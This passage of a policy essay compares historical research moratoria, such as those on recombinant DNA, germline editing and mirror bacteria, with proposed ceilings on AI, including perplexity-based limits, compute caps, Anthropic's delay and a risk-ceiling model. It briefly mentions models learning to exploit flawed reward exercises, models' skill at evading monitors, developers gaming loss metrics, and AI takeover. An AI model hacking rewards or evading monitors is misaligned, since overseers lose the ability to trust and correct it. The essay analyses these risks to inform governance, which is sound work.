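Scientists sometimes pause research before governments ask them to. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms, and as far as anyone knows, they all did. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and recommended that most of the work resume, with precautions matched to the risk. The American government issued rules in 1976 and relaxed them within a few years as evidence of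 safety built up.

The 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments was easy to keep because few laboratories could do them, the laboratories' leaders knew each other, and the delay lasted only about seven months. It had no effect on people who worked in secret. According to Zilinskas, the Soviet weapons programme was adopting the same genetic techniques in those years.

Scientists tried something similar with heritable human genome editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants can inherit. At an international summit in 2015, the organisers said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the technique was safe and had broad public support. In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

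One person was enough to break the limit, and others learned of it mainly because he wanted them to know. But the reaction strengthened the limit. A 2020 review found that 75 of 96 countries with relevant rules prohibited the practice and that none explicitly allowed it. In 2025 three organisations in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. Most couples lose little under these restrictions, because doctors can usually test embryos and choose one without the inherited disease. Couples may lose more if editing becomes a way to enhance children. By late 2025 several American start-ups were already working towards editing embryos, including one that had raised about $30 million.

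The most recent attempt concerns mirror bacteria, which do not exist yet and whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all known life. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had been working towards mirror cells themselves, warned in the journal *Science* against creating such bacteria. They feared that the bacteria could evade immune systems and spread widely. They recommended that nobody try to create them without compelling evidence of safety, and that funders refuse to pay for such work.

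Scientists and policymakers discussed the proposal at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. Researchers mostly agree that a mirror-image bacterium should not be built, but they disagree about how early to stop the work leading to it. Some also want to restrict certain components, while others say that would hold back useful medical research. Individual mirror-image molecules cannot reproduce, and they may provide longer-lasting drugs without the need to build a bacterium.

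This comes close to what premise 2 requires, since scientists recognised the danger of mirror bacteria when they thought it would take at least a decade to create them. For the same reason, the limit has not been seriously tested. Nobody has yet had to give up a finished product or watch a rival get ahead, and the warning will have to persuade people who enter the field long after 2024.

A taboo among scientists can also end suddenly. For decades climate scientists discouraged research on geoengineering, such as cooling the planet with particles high in the atmosphere. According to the research group AI Impacts in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023), the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, and the number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years. Even so, opposition has prevented most outdoor experiments.

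### Which limits last

| Limit | Who had to obey | How others could see a breach | What people could use instead | How it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amish home telephones | Each congregation | Neighbours | Shared phones outside the house | Since 1910 in Lancaster County, with changes |
| Better guns in Japan | Gunsmiths and lords | Licences and inspections | Old guns, in peacetime | About two centuries, until foreign threats |
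| Biological weapons | All states | Defectors and accidents | Nuclear weapons, for a few states | Secretly broken from the start |
| Nuclear tests | States with the bomb | Earthquake sensors | Simulations | Mostly, since the late 1990s |
| CFCs | All producers | Air samples | Other chemicals | Since 1987, with one large breach |
| Gene-splicing experiments | A few laboratories | Colleagues | Other experiments | Seven months, as planned |
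| Heritable genome editing | Fertility clinics and laboratories | Announcements and informers | Choosing among embryos | One known breach, in 2018 |

Outsiders could measure breaches of the limits on CFCs and nuclear tests from abroad, and the main actors had substitutes they were happy to use. The Soviet programme shows that a limit can fail when outsiders cannot see what is happening and the government still wants the weapon. This pattern is plausible, but there are too few cases to call it a law.

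Most of the international limits are also recent. Laplace's rule, which uses only the record so far, implies that a limit that has held for 50 years has about an even chance of lasting another 50, but only about a 5 percent chance of lasting another thousand.

### How the choice of cases affects the lesson

People who look only at famous weapons may become too pessimistic about restraint. Maas points out that the weapons states built are much better remembered than the ones they rejected. One rejected weapon was a bomb proposed by the physicist Edward Teller, which would have been some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, though he says many need much more analysis.

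A list of abandoned technologies can mislead in the other direction, because many may have failed for ordinary reasons. Nuclear-powered aircraft were dangerous, but they were also very expensive. The essay attributes the early decline of electric cars partly to petrol cars seeming more masculine, but weak batteries are a more obvious explanation. It also lists a 250-year Tokugawa ban on firearms, which Enomoto's evidence contradicts. Other technologies on the list may have been developed in secret without anyone finding out. In 1985 a researcher could have put biological weapons near the top of such a list, while the Soviet Union was secretly developing them in breach of the 1972 convention.

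AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter test. It looks for cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. The group has investigated geoengineering, nuclear power and challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that geoengineering could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century.

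That figure is the benefit to the whole world, and no company or government could have kept most of it. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation. A contributor to *Efficacy of AI Activism*, an online discussion of similar examples, adds that no companies were willing to spend tens of billions of dollars lobbying against those bans. These cases are therefore mainly evidence about technologies that nobody powerful wanted very badly, while a ceiling would also have to stop technologies that powerful people do want.

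Still, a country that holds back a technology does not always lose its lead, and a limit can survive some countries breaking it if they are far enough behind. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* notes that Russia and China relaxed some of their rules during the Covid-19 pandemic and approved vaccines before Western countries did, but that these vaccines worked less well because the best medical research was still in the West.

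The cases show that people can hold back a particular technology for decades, sometimes worldwide, and that not every useful invention is inevitable. None of them involved a lasting worldwide ceiling on technology as a whole. Several of the limits depended on progress in other technologies: new refrigerants replaced CFCs, computers replaced nuclear tests, and some Amish gave up their mobile phones only once a newer kind of telephone was available.

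## Proposed ceilings on artificial intelligence

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a harder case than CFCs or nuclear tests, because it has no obvious substitute and some of the world's richest companies are building it. It is also the technology people now most often propose to cap. Their proposals differ in what they would forbid and what would end the limit.

### Three kinds of limit

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. The statement calls for a ban on developing AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that such AI can be built safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports building it. The signers include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

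The statement proposes a prohibition that would last until both of its conditions were met, and would be permanent if either never was. It sets no numerical threshold and names no one to judge, so developers would have to recognise a superintelligence before anyone had built one. A company trying to make a slightly better model could violate the prohibition without knowing it.

In his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed forbidding AI systems that combine high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence. Developers could keep improving systems that don't combine all three. For example, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins is very capable but only in one narrow field, and a self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive. Because the three properties are hard to measure, Aguirre would also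 cap computation at 10^27 operations to train a model and 10^20 operations a second to run it.

A later disclosure suggests that the training cap is too loose. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) reported that Anthropic, where he is chief science officer, had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of those models advanced the frontier with less than a tenth of the computation Aguirre would allow. Outsiders had assumed much higher figures, so a regulator who relied on their estimates would have set the limit too high to stop anyone.

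The newest kind of limit can change over time. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each successive threshold. The limits could rise as confidence in safety grows and as people themselves become more capable. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future.

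They also argue that even a perfectly aligned AI, meaning one that has the goals its makers intended, might be uncontrollable if it were far beyond human understanding. If that is right, solving alignment would not be enough to justify removing the limit. But they still call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary by the education writer Stephen Downes (2026), describes the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is too harsh if a developer who cannot show adequate safeguards really has to stop, but it is fair as long as nobody has said what the first threshold is or who decides whether the safeguards are good enough. The plan resembles Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit, except that it has no regulator who can punish a breach.

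### Perplexity as a measure of level

A moving limit still needs a measure of how capable a model is. Eight days earlier, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) had proposed measuring how well a model predicts text. He argues that most of a modern model's abilities come from one simple process, learning to predict text.

In this first stage of training, called pretraining, the model reads an enormous amount of text and learns to guess the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Researchers then test it on text it has not seen. If the model gave the correct token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p. The average over N tokens is the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity:

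L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p.

Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, the same uncertainty as a choice between two equally likely tokens. If the probability is 0.41, the loss is about 0.9 and the perplexity about 2.4. Lower values of either measure mean better prediction, so a ceiling on capability corresponds to a minimum loss.

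Pachocki published the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample from the company's own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.9 to 0.7 would take nine years at the earlier rate and about 15 months at the recent one. Ord worries that the sudden change in rate is an artefact of the measurement. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test sample is small.

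Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but he does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before crossing it. One requirement would be a new way to monitor models, because he expects today's method of reading their written reasoning to become less reliable.

This makes premise 2 easier to satisfy in one respect, because nobody has to foresee a particular dangerous ability. But the number comes from extending a trend. The definition of perplexity does not imply that 0.70 is safe or that 0.67 is unsafe.

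Loss per token is also hard to compare across companies. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. If one divides the page into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,400, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.71. An inspector could fix this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters, which is the same for both, and by testing every company's models on the same secret text.

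A lower loss does not always mean a more accurate model either. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a more confident model can have a lower loss despite making more mistakes. Suppose one model answers every yes-or-no question correctly, giving the right answer a probability of 60 percent. Its loss is 0.51. A second model is 99 percent confident every time but wrong on a tenth of the questions. Its loss is 0.47, so a limit based on loss would stop the second model first.

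### What a limit on loss leaves out

Kaplan mainly objects that pretraining is only the first stage of training. In the second, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for solving problems, writing working code and behaving as they want. This can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. Kaplan compared the losses of four OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

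| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A rule against training models to a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Three Anthropic models had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan also thinks companies could easily cheat by changing a model's training so that its loss looks worse while its abilities stay the same. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that gives the letter Z zero probability has infinite perplexity on any text that contains a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. A smaller change would be harder to notice. If a model gave a one-in-a-million probability to a punctuation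 mark that makes up one token in 200, its loss would rise by about 0.07, from 0.68 to 0.75.

Finally, a limit on pretraining could push companies to use more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier for alignment. A model rewarded in a badly designed exercise may learn to exploit the exercise's flaws instead of doing the task. Anthropic uses thousands of training exercises and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

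Larsen and colleagues of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, accept most of these criticisms but still favour a cap on perplexity. They think auditors would catch the worst cheating and companies could improve the standard over time. They worry more that unused training methods would build up, and that a company that broke the rule, or a thief, could use them to catch up quickly. They also think pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They would therefore add limits on research into pretraining methods.

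Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's abilities after all its training, its skill at evading monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures are more closely tied to the danger than loss is, but they are harder for outsiders to check. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had unusually good access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers advance. Companies that share a limit would have to show inspectors the information they most want to keep from each other.

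### A delay of six weeks

Anthropic has meanwhile slowed down a little on its own. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He considers six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

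Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run may barely postpone the arrival of dangerous AI. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's model gives a median postponement of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic did not stop its research, so the run will presumably start in January with better methods than it would have had in November and make up most of the lost time. The estimate depends on a forecasting model and does not count any benefit from better security. A company that used the six weeks to prevent the theft of its model could have achieved a lot even if dangerous AI arrived no later.

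Amodei also proposes a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. If the company kept to it throughout the period of fastest progress, Lifland expects it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Lifland's estimates for the longer wait are about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. A wait has more effect than delaying a single run because it applies to every new model.

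Amodei wants AI development to go just slowly enough to be steered, which is not a ceiling. He rejects "stopping or pausing" it as infeasible and undesirable.

### A limit on risk and a limit on delay

A regulator could instead cap the risk directly, without having to infer it from a loss or a test score. But competition from rivals limits how long a country can wait. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan asks when a regulator can promise both that the monthly hazard will stay below a ceiling and that no AI capability will arrive more than a year late.

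Gan's scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it beats top experts at virtually all mental tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, defined as people irreversibly losing control of AI. The ceiling caps the combined hazard from three companies at 0.0492 a month, which means a 4.8 percent chance of catastrophe in any month spent at that level.

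Without any safety research, simply operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Safety knowledge has to reduce it by that factor. If companies devoted all their computing power to safety, the hazard would halve every 2.9 months, and the whole reduction would take 17.2 months. But nobody knows how productive safety research will be. Let a be its productivity relative to this scenario, so that a = 0.5 means it produces half as much protection a month. The minimum time in months is then

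T = 17.2 / a.

The two promises allow 30 months in total, 18 for development at full speed and 12 for delay. So *a* must be at least 17.2/30, or about 0.57. If *a* might be lower, no rule can guarantee that the regulator keeps both promises.

That minimum leaves no computing power for developing the AI, so a workable plan needs somewhat more. Gan proposes that companies spend the first year entirely on safety research and then repeat the full-speed path a year late. Computing power quadruples during that year, so the same development work takes an eighth of the total instead of half, and safety research gets the rest. This plan keeps both promises if a is at least 0.69. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed with the scenario's normal productivity.

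This leaves customers without AI services for 30 months, so they lose 13 percent of the value of five years of services. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, a plan with seven and a half months of learning is enough, and customers lose 4.1 percent.

Most of the important inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project, including the 18 months, the 75 percent, the number of companies, the year of permissible delay, and an estimate that a system of risk assessments and government caps would lower the chance of catastrophe to 40 percent. Gan derives the productivity of safety research from the 40 percent figure by treating such a system as equivalent to a 12-month pause. Other inputs are illustrative, such as the assumption that computing power doubles every six months. Gan also cites forecasters who put the danger much lower. One group estimates a 25 percent chance of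 an AI takeover by 2100, and the median AI researcher in surveys gave between 5 and 10 percent.

If the danger at full speed were 25 percent and the regulator kept the same ceiling, the minimum productivity would fall from 0.57 to about 0.35. The promises would be easier to keep because the final model would need less protection.

A monthly ceiling also does not guarantee a low total risk. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77 percent, slightly higher than at full speed. Under Gan's plan the chance is 8 percent, because the hazard stays far below the ceiling until the final stage. A regulator who wanted to limit the total would have to cap cumulative risk as well.

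### Rivals and lost benefits

The deadline in Gan's model exists only because a rival might catch up. Productivity would have to be at least 0.72 with six months to spare instead of 12, but only 0.22 with five years. An agreement that included the rival could therefore make a strict ceiling possible even if safety research were slow.

Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how slow safe AI development will be. Amodei objects to a halt partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, and puts the American lead over China at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. Amodei believes companies can make the risks very small by building AI carefully. Lifland thinks this would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, so wants a pause as soon as possible while the United States negotiates with China. If the talks failed, Lifland would want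 development to resume as slowly as the competition allowed.

Under Gan's formula, meeting the ceiling would take at least 69 months if safety research were a quarter as productive as in the scenario. The delay relative to full-speed development would be at least 51 months, longer than any lead that either of them describes. Anyone who thinks research might be that slow needs an agreement with China or a much looser ceiling. Gan's model doesn't show whether China would agree, because it represents the rival only as a fixed deadline.

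Amodei's other objection is that a halt would give up AI's benefits, above all in medicine. Gan's 13 percent does not show how large that loss would be, because it counts the value of AI services to customers over five years and not, for example, the lives a new treatment would save. In mathematics, Anthropic's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem open since 1859, in November 2026. A ceiling at the level of AI a year earlier might well have prevented that proof.

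People could still use existing AI under such a ceiling, and other research could continue. How much patients would lose would depend on how long the limit lasted, as in Bostrom's calculations.

### The dispute over cryptography

In early December 2026 the *New York Times* reported that the US National Security Agency had requested a much narrower limit. The agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure, and leave further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. In a joint statement on 5 December they said these posed no immediate threat to the public. They announced no pause, but had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

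The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued against slowing the research in the essay *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*. She favours careful disclosure, but thinks nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

An invented example shows when that argument works. Suppose a widely used code has a flaw, replacing the code takes five years, and a hostile group will find the flaw in three. If friendly researchers find it today, people are exposed for two years. If those researchers first pause for two years, the replacement is ready only after seven, and people are exposed for four. But if the hostile group depends on the friendly researchers' work, perhaps by stealing their models, the pause also delays the attack by two years, and people are still exposed for only two.

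Goldwasser's argument is therefore strong if other groups can make the discoveries on their own. It also depends on a remedy being available, since cryptographers can usually replace a broken code with a better one. Pausing research on a weapon against which there is no defence would not do the same harm, because there would be no remedy to delay.
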